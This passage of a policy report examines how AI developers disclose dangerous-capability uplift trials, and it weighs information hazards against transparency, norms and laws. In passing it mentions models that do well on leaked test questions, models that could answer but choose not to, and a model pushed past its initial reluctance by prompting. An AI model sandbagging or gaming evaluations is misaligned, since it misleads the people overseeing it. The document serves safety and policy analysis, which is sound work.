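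### System cards since June 2026

The system card for Mythos 5, published in June 2026, includes a small chemistry trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet-only group but gives no scores for either group in its account of the results.

It is hard to know what Anthropic meant by "significant". Pairing each of the seven people in one group with each of the three in the other gives 21 pairs. In a standard rank-based test, the result would be significant at the 5% level only if the person with the model did better in at least 20 of them. Either the model made a very large difference, or Anthropic meant the word in its everyday sense. Publishing the ten scores would have settled the question without revealing anything about chemistry.

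Anthropic considered a different exercise the strongest sign that the model might be able to replace rare experts. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three that had one.

The task was defensive, so Anthropic could describe it in more detail than a weapons task. However, every pair had the model, so there was no control group to show how well they would have done without it. Expert graders instead estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools.

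Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, so it added classifiers for advanced biology to Fable 5.

Later cards have relied on similar exercises. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five pairs, and this time the pairs with specialists did slightly better. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The card describes no internet-only group. Experts also rated, from 0 to 4, how much the model helped them with dangerous scenarios. Two chemists found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

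*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but objects that this conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts. With so few, one person's opinion can change the overall finding. The review also calls it "highly concerning" that Anthropic did not ask outsiders to check the unpublished evidence on chemical and biological risks, as it had for some other risks.

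The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, describes exercises on two new topics with 16 participants each. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. On one topic, graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the threshold but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have shown that it did.

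Mythos 5 saved an estimated 72.5 days and Mythos 5.2 an estimated 15 days, but this doesn't mean the newer model was less helpful, because the tasks were different and in both cases graders had to imagine how long people would take without AI. A series of such exercises cannot show a trend unless some of the tasks stay the same.

Participants' own impressions can't replace a control group either. For Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 people on one topic and 14 of the 16 on the other believed they could not have finished in time without the model. Over the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs did.

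Outside testers have also examined OpenAI's models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes benchmarks and expert assessments of one model, which scored higher than every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. These results are weak evidence about how much the model would help a novice, because the gains in the benchmark study were much larger than those in the laboratory.

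### Did positive results come with less detail?

The table includes only trials that compared people with and without a model. Amazon's trial belongs here too.

| Trial | Participants | Result | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people of mixed expertise | No significant uplift | Methods and results, but not the models' names |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | No significant uplift | Average gains for each group, but not the answers |
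| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | No significant uplift on the main measure | Counts, pass marks, analysis plan and code, but not the transcripts |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate | Methods and estimates, but not all the questions |
| Amazon, 2026 | 527 people with a little training | Material uplift in one domain | Recruitment, scoring method and thresholds |
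| Mythos Preview, 2026 | 28 biologists in three groups | Significantly better protocols | Group sizes and average failures with each model, but not the protocols |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | 10 chemists | "Significant uplift" | Group sizes and a general description of strengths and weaknesses |

Researchers don't always say less when they find something dangerous. The least detailed result is positive and the most detailed is null, but the studies by Amazon and by Zhang and colleagues also had positive results, and both describe their methods at length.

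The amount of detail published seems to depend more on where a result appears than on how alarming it is. Amazon's team and Zhang and colleagues each wrote a research paper about a single study, whereas Anthropic summarised its trials in a few paragraphs of a long system card. Anthropic was also brief about reassuring results. It gave fewer numbers for the Mythos Preview catastrophe exercise, in which nobody produced a convincing plan, than for the virology trial, where the model helped.

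The danger of the task probably also affects what gets published. Active Site's tasks were harmless, so it could have published its pass marks whatever the result. Anthropic's participants worked on material much closer to real weapons, so even a null result would have left Anthropic with plans it could not safely release. Seven trials are too few to separate these explanations, and nobody outside the companies knows how many others they ran but did not report.

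Readers also need to know whether the missing material would change the conclusion. SecureBio promises to tell them this whenever it redacts its own assessments, and it does not let AI developers remove results to hide unfavourable findings. In its account of the Mythos 5 chemistry trial, Anthropic does not say whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

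## How can publishing an evaluation do harm?

Some of what companies leave out of their reports could help someone who wants to do harm. An attacker might find usable instructions in a report, or learn from it how to get more out of a model. The report might also draw an attacker's attention to something they hadn't considered. Finally, a rival company might learn that it is behind and cut corners on safety to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues warn of all four dangers, but each arises only under certain conditions.

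### Usable content

The most obvious danger is that a report gives an attacker useful information, such as a participant's complete plan. This can cause harm only if the plan is correct, the attacker couldn't easily get it elsewhere, and they have the skill and equipment to carry it out, which most of Active Site's novices lacked even with an AI model to help them.

Most plans from uplift trials would fail the first condition, so the graders' notes on what is wrong with them may be more dangerous than the plans.

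Publishing test questions carries a different risk, because someone could train an open-weight model on the questions and answers and so teach it the skills the test was meant to detect. A few dozen questions would probably teach it little, but a large set with expert answers might teach it a lot.

Publishing an evaluation's questions can also make its results unreliable. If the questions end up in a later model's training data, the model may do well without being safe, whether or not its developer intended this. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. They suggest keeping some evaluations private.

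### Elicitation methods

Publishing an elicitation method is dangerous if the method works on a model an attacker can use and the attacker would not otherwise have thought of it. Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution when the method took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities based on a conference of AI scientists, says a company or country may have an interest in warning others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, so that everyone can prepare. But it says methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

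*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) provides a harmless example. It reproduces the messages a researcher used to make Claude Mythos Preview look for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. At first the model wouldn't work on the problem because it considered progress impossible. The researcher replied that models tend to give up too soon and need a lot of prompting. After a few more messages like this and three days of work, the model found a new method.

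Those messages revealed very little, since anyone might think of telling a model to try harder. A training recipe that took specialists months to develop would be much more useful to an attacker.

A method can also become more dangerous after publication. Outsiders can't do much with it while only the developer has a model strong enough to make it work. But open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on some cyber tasks, so an attacker may not have to wait long for a suitable model.

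If researchers train a model to be dangerous and then release its weights, attackers don't need to know how it was trained. Shevlane and colleagues say that creating such a model, if it takes original research, is arguably comparable to gain-of-function research in virology, which gives viruses new or stronger abilities.

### Attention

Even a report that contains no instructions can help an attacker by showing that something is possible. Shevlane and colleagues mention the idea that in the 1940s, the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it could be built. They worry that evaluation results could similarly encourage governments to invest in new weapons.

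A positive result can prompt an attacker to try using AI only if they did not already know it could help, or had thought the idea hopeless. After years of headlines about AI and biological weapons, few people would probably learn anything new from another positive result. Attackers would find it more useful to learn which model helps most or which has the weakest safeguards.

The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness in its safeguards before the report comes out, so attackers can no longer exploit it. Nobody can do this for open weights. When government testers reported that Kimi K3, which is free to download, had completed a simulated attack on a company network, they told defenders what to prepare for but also alerted attackers to a model they could use.

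### Signals to rivals

If a company publishes impressive results before releasing a model, its competitors may rush out their own models and spend less time testing them. Dangerous capabilities tend to go together with general ability, so a rival that sees strong results on a weapons or hacking test may conclude that it is falling behind overall.

Publishing an evaluation can do harm if the report tells a rival developer something new and the rival responds by neglecting safety. The results matter less after the model's general release, when rivals can test it themselves.

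There is only weak evidence that the system card for Mythos Preview had this effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to matching that model about three weeks later, but three weeks is very little time to train and test a frontier model, so OpenAI had probably done most of the work before it saw the card. Better evidence would be a rival that shortened its safety testing after reading a competitor's results, but outsiders can rarely see this.

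Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers promptly tell each other about alignment problems, meaning signs that a model doesn't behave as intended. For dangerous capabilities, developers would report only that a model had passed some high threshold, and withhold the details until deployment. This would reveal less about the model, but rivals would still learn that someone had built a model that passed the threshold.

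### Who gains more from publication?

The same report may also help people trying to prevent harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to work out whether it helps them more than it helps people trying to cause harm. They wrote after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, when both the company and its critics were borrowing arguments from computer security.

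Attackers gain from a publication only what they would not have found out anyway. Some could make the discovery themselves, while others couldn't use it even after reading the paper. Publication makes the most difference to people in between, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone".

Who is in that zone depends on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight mostly helps capable attackers, who can work out the rest. Finished code helps less capable ones, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

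Defenders also benefit only if the evaluation tells them something new, and even then someone has to find a fix and get it to everyone who needs it. Some dangerous knowledge doesn't lead to a fix. For example, the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb, but it doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

Software flaws are at the other extreme. A company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to its users automatically, so publishing a flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, at least if the company hears about it first.

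Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in door locks that a researcher published in 2003. In buildings where one master key opens every door, someone with an ordinary key could work out the shape of the master key. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, which meant replacing locks building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, although publishing such weaknesses was normal in his own field, computer security.

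Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI research to be more like the locks, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software patch can change that. Software that detects fake voices might help, but attackers can train their own systems to evade it, and using it would require monitoring private calls. They add that the defenders are often large technology companies, which might well have discovered the same thing themselves.

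They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. The framework leaves out every benefit of publication other than security, so this conclusion does not mean that researchers should keep those results secret.

Their examples are mostly about fake text and voices. An uplift evaluation can be closer to the software case, because the developer of a closed model can retrain it or add a classifier, and every user gets the safer version at once. However, this fixes only that developer's model. If the evaluation shows that any sufficiently strong model can help novices, other developers have to act too, and some of them may already have published their weights. Defences outside the AI industry, such as better screening of orders for dangerous materials, take longer still.

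Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and say researchers should consider what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every group could use the others as its excuse. Still, a company can't make its rivals keep quiet, so secrecy achieves little if one of them is about to publish.

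### The 1918 influenza virus

Biologists faced a similar decision in 2005. Researchers had used tissue preserved from victims of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people, to piece together the virus's genetic sequence. A team at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then rebuilt the virus and tested it in mice. In October, *Nature* published the last part of the sequence and *Science* published the reconstruction.

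Shortly before publication, the US health secretary asked a new advisory body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to look at the papers. The board voted unanimously for publication, and wanted the reconstruction paper to explain the work's public health value and the team's safety precautions. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, objected to being asked so late.

Supporters of publication argued that other scientists needed the sequence to learn what made the virus so deadly, to recognise similar changes in bird flu, and to work on drugs and vaccines. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy replied in the *New York Times* that the journals could have published the main insights and kept the full sequence for vetted scientists.

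People still disagree about the danger and about whether the benefits required the full sequence to be public. In 2005, few laboratories could have rebuilt the virus. Synthetic DNA has since become much cheaper and the necessary skills more common, so more people are now in the Goldilocks zone, and nobody can withdraw the sequence. No known attack has used it.

Someone deciding whether to publish an uplift evaluation has to look ahead in the same way, but over a shorter period. A vague description that a novice can't use today might become usable with the help of next year's model.

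### Weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026, Anthropic had to decide three times how much to publish about weaknesses its models had found in cryptography. These findings came from capability tests, not uplift trials, but they raised the same disclosure problem.

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

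Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published the full method on 28 July, with code that demonstrates it. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Publication carried little risk because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, and it let other cryptographers check the attack by running the code.

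In the same post, Anthropic raised the problem of what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with an immediate effect on real systems. Within months, it faced a similar problem. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said they had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

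Between these two announcements, on 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. One paper contained a new attack on some of the problems those standards rely on. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current standards, this attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which already required far more than anyone could carry out.

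| Finding | Is the target in use? | Is the attack practical? | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | No | Only against the smallest version, if at all | The full method and code |
| Lattices, November | Yes, in current standards | No | The full papers |
| Internet cryptography, December | Yes | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies | That weaknesses exist, but not where or how |

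So the harm depends on whether anyone is using the target and how close the attack is to working. The lattice papers concerned standards already in use, but publishing the papers gave attackers nothing they could use soon. The review group expects someone to improve the attack, though it is unclear whether this will ever threaten the standards in practice.

The harm also depends on how long a fix takes. HAWK's designers could simply withdraw it, but moving the internet to new cryptography takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027, even after bringing their plans forward. If they had published the method in December, attackers could have used it while most of the world was still exposed.

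Help with biological weapons is more like the December case than it is like HAWK, because people cannot stop being vulnerable to disease, and new vaccines take time. An evaluation that uses a harmless stand-in task, as Active Site's did, is closer to HAWK because its details don't describe a working attack.

### The effects of saying very little

Even a bare announcement reveals useful information. A skilled reader of the December statement learns that the weaknesses exist, that they are in the mathematics, not in faulty programming, and that AI models can find them. The companies also say the weaknesses are not in the new standards, which narrows the search. They withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, perhaps because the dates would help a rival judge which models can find such weaknesses.

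Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to protect its owners' coins, fell sharply that week, starting before the companies' statement. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Bitcoin dropped by as much as 14% the next day. The Straits Times' *Bitcoin hits two-year low as AI, quantum concerns rattle crypto* attributes the drop to the urgency of the warnings and the lack of detail, in a market that had already been falling for months.

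Bitcoin's price kept falling after that. The Block's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography* (2026) reports a price of about $43,560 on the afternoon of the joint statement, 9.8% lower than a day earlier. Nobody had shown that Bitcoin was affected, but owners could not rule it out without knowing which algorithms were weak. Giving them that information would also have revealed it to attackers.

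The warnings also had useful effects. The exchange Binance and the financial firm River started moving coins to safer addresses, and nine Bitcoin developers said they would draft proposals for stronger signatures by the end of January.

Secrecy had already caused alarm in November. Anthropic had shared its lattice results with several cryptographers two weeks before publication, and rumours spread that AI companies had broken modern cryptography. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that these fears proved unfounded once the papers came out. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, complaining that Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". He asked why people like him had been left to reassure the public that cryptocurrencies were safe.

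Anthropic could have said earlier, without revealing the attack, which systems were not affected. The companies did some of this in the December statement, where they said that the new standards were safe and that the weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice papers.

Anthropic and OpenAI also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies' argument supports continuing to look for weaknesses, so that defenders learn of them early, but it is much weaker support for publishing the methods, because publication would immediately give them to an adversary who would otherwise need another year to find them.

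### Has a published evaluation ever helped an attacker?

There is very little evidence that this has happened. Shevlane and colleagues present their hazards as possibilities and cite no case of an attacker using a published evaluation. Song and colleagues say only that elicitation methods "could be sensitive". The fall in Bitcoin's price shows that an announcement can frighten people, but not that it can help an attacker.

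The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that publication is safe. Attackers don't usually say where they got their ideas, and someone who learned from a report only that a model was worth trying would leave no trace of having read it. Evaluators have also withheld much of the material most likely to help attackers, so we can learn little from the record about what would happen if they published it.

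Suppose published evaluations had helped five attackers, and investigators had a 10% chance of tracing each case back to an evaluation. They would have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of tracing none. If someone initially thought evaluations were equally likely to have helped five attackers or none, then after hearing of no traced cases they should still think there is about a 37% chance that evaluations helped five.

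Developers of closed models could look for better evidence in their own records. If a report describes a way of getting dangerous help from a model, the developer can check whether more users try it in the following weeks. Open-weight models have no central records to check.

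## What is lost without publication, and what do norms and laws require?

Nobody has shown that a published evaluation helped an attacker, but withholding details already makes developers' reports harder to assess. A reader told only that a trial found "no significant uplift" can't tell whether the trial was large enough to detect any.

They also cannot tell how hard the developer tried to get the model to succeed. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. An attacker who recognises a good answer and tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. A report that gives the 10% figure but not how the developer counted attempts could make the model look much safer than it is.

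Readers also have reasons not to rely on a company's word. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. AI developers have a similar motive to hide alarming results, which can lead to costly safeguards and delay a release, though the Merck case doesn't show that they do so.

### What Epoch AI could not find out

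In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. They found no published information on whether four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had run such tests.

The other four had published something, but Ho and Berg could clearly interpret only the results on publicly described benchmarks, for which they could usually see example questions. Such benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models were already close to the maximum score on most of them. Low scores on these benchmarks are reassuring, but high scores are hard to interpret because answering questions is so different from making a weapon.

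For most other tests, Ho and Berg could do little more than trust the company. Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet, and the internet group scored 25%. Anthropic would have treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk, but five times 25% is 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. The scale may have gone higher, but the system card gave neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell how close the model had come to the threshold.

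Publishing the marking scheme might have helped an attacker, but publishing the range of possible scores would not have. Ho and Berg found that other harmless details had also been left out, such as who had done the red-teaming, and concluded that fear of spreading dangerous information could not explain all the secrecy.

They also could not compare models from different companies. OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody could say how it would have done in Anthropic's trial. OpenAI reported four biological evaluations for o3 and o4-mini, while Anthropic reported ten for Claude Opus 4, and a model can look safer just because its developer tested it less.

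Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely right to introduce stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The published evidence neither showed nor ruled out that the model could help amateurs make a weapon. Such weak evidence may justify adding a precaution but would not justify removing one.

Later reports have answered some of these complaints. Ho and Berg thought only physical trials could address the objection that novices lack laboratory skills. Active Site has since run such a trial, but it leaves open another common objection, that attackers would struggle to get the equipment.

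Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gave the maximum score, which the Opus 4 card had omitted, but the later Mythos 5 card reported no scores for either group in its chemistry trial. Different companies' models have become easier to compare on benchmarks and cyber tests, because SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute give them the same tasks. Comparison has improved much less for uplift trials, where Anthropic has compared its new models with its older ones.

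### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

Ho and Berg ask whom these evaluations are for, since scientists, policymakers and the public need different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum had proposed an answer in March 2025 by sorting the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, an outline of the method, who took part and the study's limitations. Usually also the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings |
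| Trusted networks | Government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers, among others | Detailed threat scenarios, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of the results and a general account of how the team enhanced the model |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, its training data and private test sets |

The Forum would share information more widely only when highly confident that this would not create an information or attention hazard. It makes an exception for public benchmarks, whose methods and results developers should publish in full.

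The Forum makes no such exception for uplift studies. It wants their in-depth methods kept private or shared only within trusted networks. The public would learn that a controlled trial took place, roughly how it worked and what it found, but not enough to repeat it.

But the Forum describes its tiers as general recommendations, and Active Site disclosed much more about a trial that the Forum helped fund. The same openness would be appropriate for any uplift trial with a safe enough stand-in task.

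The Forum also suggests a compromise on elicitation, where experts disagreed most. A developer could tell the public how many hours it spent trying to bring out a model's full capabilities, or that it gave the model certain kinds of tools, and share the details only within trusted networks. Readers could then at least tell when a developer had made little effort.

### Should alarming results come with less detail?

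For several items, the right tier depends on what the evaluation found. For example, developers would normally name the model they tested, but not if the results revealed a weakness that could significantly increase the risk of a biological attack. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months, it can share the information more widely.

The Forum reports that some experts think developers should publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the claim is true, the evidence contains little that an attacker could use. Outsiders also have more need to check the claim, because the company will rely on it to justify a release. But if a model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

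The public can therefore check reassuring results more easily than alarming ones. There is a good argument for accepting this: a developer that wrongly calls a model safe may harm other people, while one that wrongly calls a model dangerous mostly harms itself, by paying for unnecessary safeguards and losing customers.

But false alarms can hurt other people too. A classifier may block a vaccine researcher's legitimate questions, and a government may restrict a model because of the developer's own warning. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview, and a developer can't fully answer this while it withholds the evidence. Even people who believe the warning can't judge whether the safeguards cover the steps where the model helped most.

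If the result also determines how much detail a company publishes, readers can infer something about the result from missing detail. Suppose a company runs 100 evaluations, 20 of which are alarming. It publishes full methods for 90% of the reassuring ones and 10% of the alarming ones. That leaves 8 reassuring reports and 18 alarming reports without full methods. Someone who sees a report without full methods can infer, before reading the findings, that the chance of an alarming result is 18/26, or about 69%.

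A company can avoid this by deciding before the trial what it will publish, based on how dangerous the task is. It would still have to withhold an unexpected discovery, such as a new way around its safeguards, but readers could no longer treat every missing detail as a sign of trouble.

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability are hardest to handle when the model is close to a threshold. The argument that such claims need more openness assumes that the evidence for them is fairly harmless, which was probably true when models were weak and their plans were useless. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons was much less clear-cut, and the evidence included work by a model that already gave chemists significant help. Outsiders had more reason to check that claim than earlier ones, but the material they would have needed was probably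 also more dangerous to publish.

### A standard for reporting

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is more specific than the Forum's tiers about what a reader needs. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each.

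The criteria cover six subjects:

- **Relevance to a threat.** The report should say who might misuse the model and how, which scores would suggest that the capability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose those scores before the test. It should also give an example question and answer.
- **Construction and grading.** Readers should learn how many questions there were, who wrote the marking scheme, who graded the answers and how often graders disagreed.
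- **Elicitation.** The developer should identify the version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the techniques it used to improve performance.
- **Performance.** The report should include a measure of uncertainty and the number of times the developer ran the test, as well as the score.
- **Baseline.** It should compare the model with people and describe those people, or explain why it doesn't.
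- **Interpretation.** The developer should draw an overall conclusion, say what evidence would overturn it, predict how the next models will do and mention any notable disagreements. It should also say how much time it had to interpret the results before deployment.

In a hypothetical example, a developer states before testing a model that a score below 60%, the average for science students, would be strong evidence that the model cannot troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that it can, and would lead to further tests. Readers can then see that the test is much better at ruling out the capability than at establishing it.

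McCaslin and colleagues give developers two ways to handle dangerous details. A developer can black out parts of an example question, as long as readers can still judge how difficult it is. If it has to leave out something more important, it can show the missing information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then provides a statement for the report. In that case, the developer loses no points for the omission.

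STREAM grades the quality of the report, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model, so a company could get full marks for describing a poor test of a dangerous model. This limit is sensible because a reader with a complete description can find the faults.

Developers' reports have not done well by this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found gaps in every report it examined.

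The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, but many of its questions also apply to the uplift trials in newer system cards. By that standard, Anthropic reported the Mythos Preview virology trial fairly well except for the baseline, but disclosed almost nothing about performance, uncertainty or the baseline in the Mythos 5 chemistry trial.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough to fill such gaps.

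### What the law requires

Developers follow STREAM and the Forum's tiers voluntarily, but some disclosure is now compulsory. The main rules in December 2026 are these:

| Rule | Status | What the public gets | What the authorities get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Summaries of the risk assessments and their results when a company deploys a model | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
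| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with faster reports of incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | Optional way to comply with the AI Act, which the EU has enforced for these models since 2 August 2026 | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk | A full report, including methods and sample outputs |
| US federal testing framework | Voluntary, and the government has not released the details | No known requirement | Access to models before release |

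California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When such a company deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

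California has written a version of the development-deployment distinction into law. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. An uplift trial on an unreleased model therefore doesn't require the company to publish anything, and neither does internal use. The company must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but that summary is exempt from public records requests. Anthropic's employees used Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before the company published the system card, and the law would allow a much longer gap.

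The law also addresses what counts as uplift. A company can disregard the risk from information that people could get in a substantially similar form from sources other than AI models of this kind. This prevents the drift that occurs when each developer compares its new model only with those already on the market.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as these concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. But they don't have to say whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

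The redaction rule has limited effect because the law requires only summaries. A company that leaves the control group's score out of a summary has not redacted anything, so it does not have to explain the omission. Its report could satisfy the law and still fail most of the criteria in STREAM. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

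SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This should help outsiders hold a company to its own thresholds, though how much depends on what the framework promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

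Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development. A company cannot break such a promise, so a duty to comply with it adds little. Stelling and colleagues also show that companies could do better using only existing practices, since a framework that combined the best of these on every criterion would score 54%.

New York's law has similar thresholds and allows redactions for the same reasons. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists some differences from California's law, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office that can add reporting or publication requirements. That office could, for example, ask for methods and control-group results without waiting for a new law. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating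 the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The EU has gone furthest in separating what a regulator sees from what the public sees. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

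A company that signs the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office agrees and has an interim report. The full report must contain every evaluation result relevant to the risk, along with the methods, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with human performance. It must also list what could foreseeably invalidate the company's safety case, as STREAM recommends. The company may redact the report only if national security law requires it.

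The company publishes a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and it can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore receive a full account of an uplift trial that the public summary covers in one sentence.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, some of them about security and independent evaluations. The Commission has not named the companies. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) adds that the AI Office can run its own evaluations, demand changes and impose fines.

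The United States has no equivalent federal law. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't say what the government tests, what would count as a bad result or whether a company has ever failed.

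### Can confidential review replace publication?

Both the EU Code and STREAM rely partly on reviewers who examine the evidence on the public's behalf. If the reviewers have enough access to find mistakes, this could resolve much of the conflict between openness and safety, because they can check a dangerous plan or a list of critical failures without publishing it.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. With the most basic access to a model, an evaluator can only ask it questions and read the answers. With more access, they can look at some of its internal calculations, and with full access they can examine all of them and train the model further.

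Even the basic level is much more useful if the developer turns off the safeguards and lets the evaluator read the model's written reasoning, which may show that the model could have answered but chose not to.

Outside evaluators often lack time more than anything else. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run benchmarks, but not to recruit, train and test hundreds of volunteers, so an outside evaluator can't repeat a trial like Amazon's before release.

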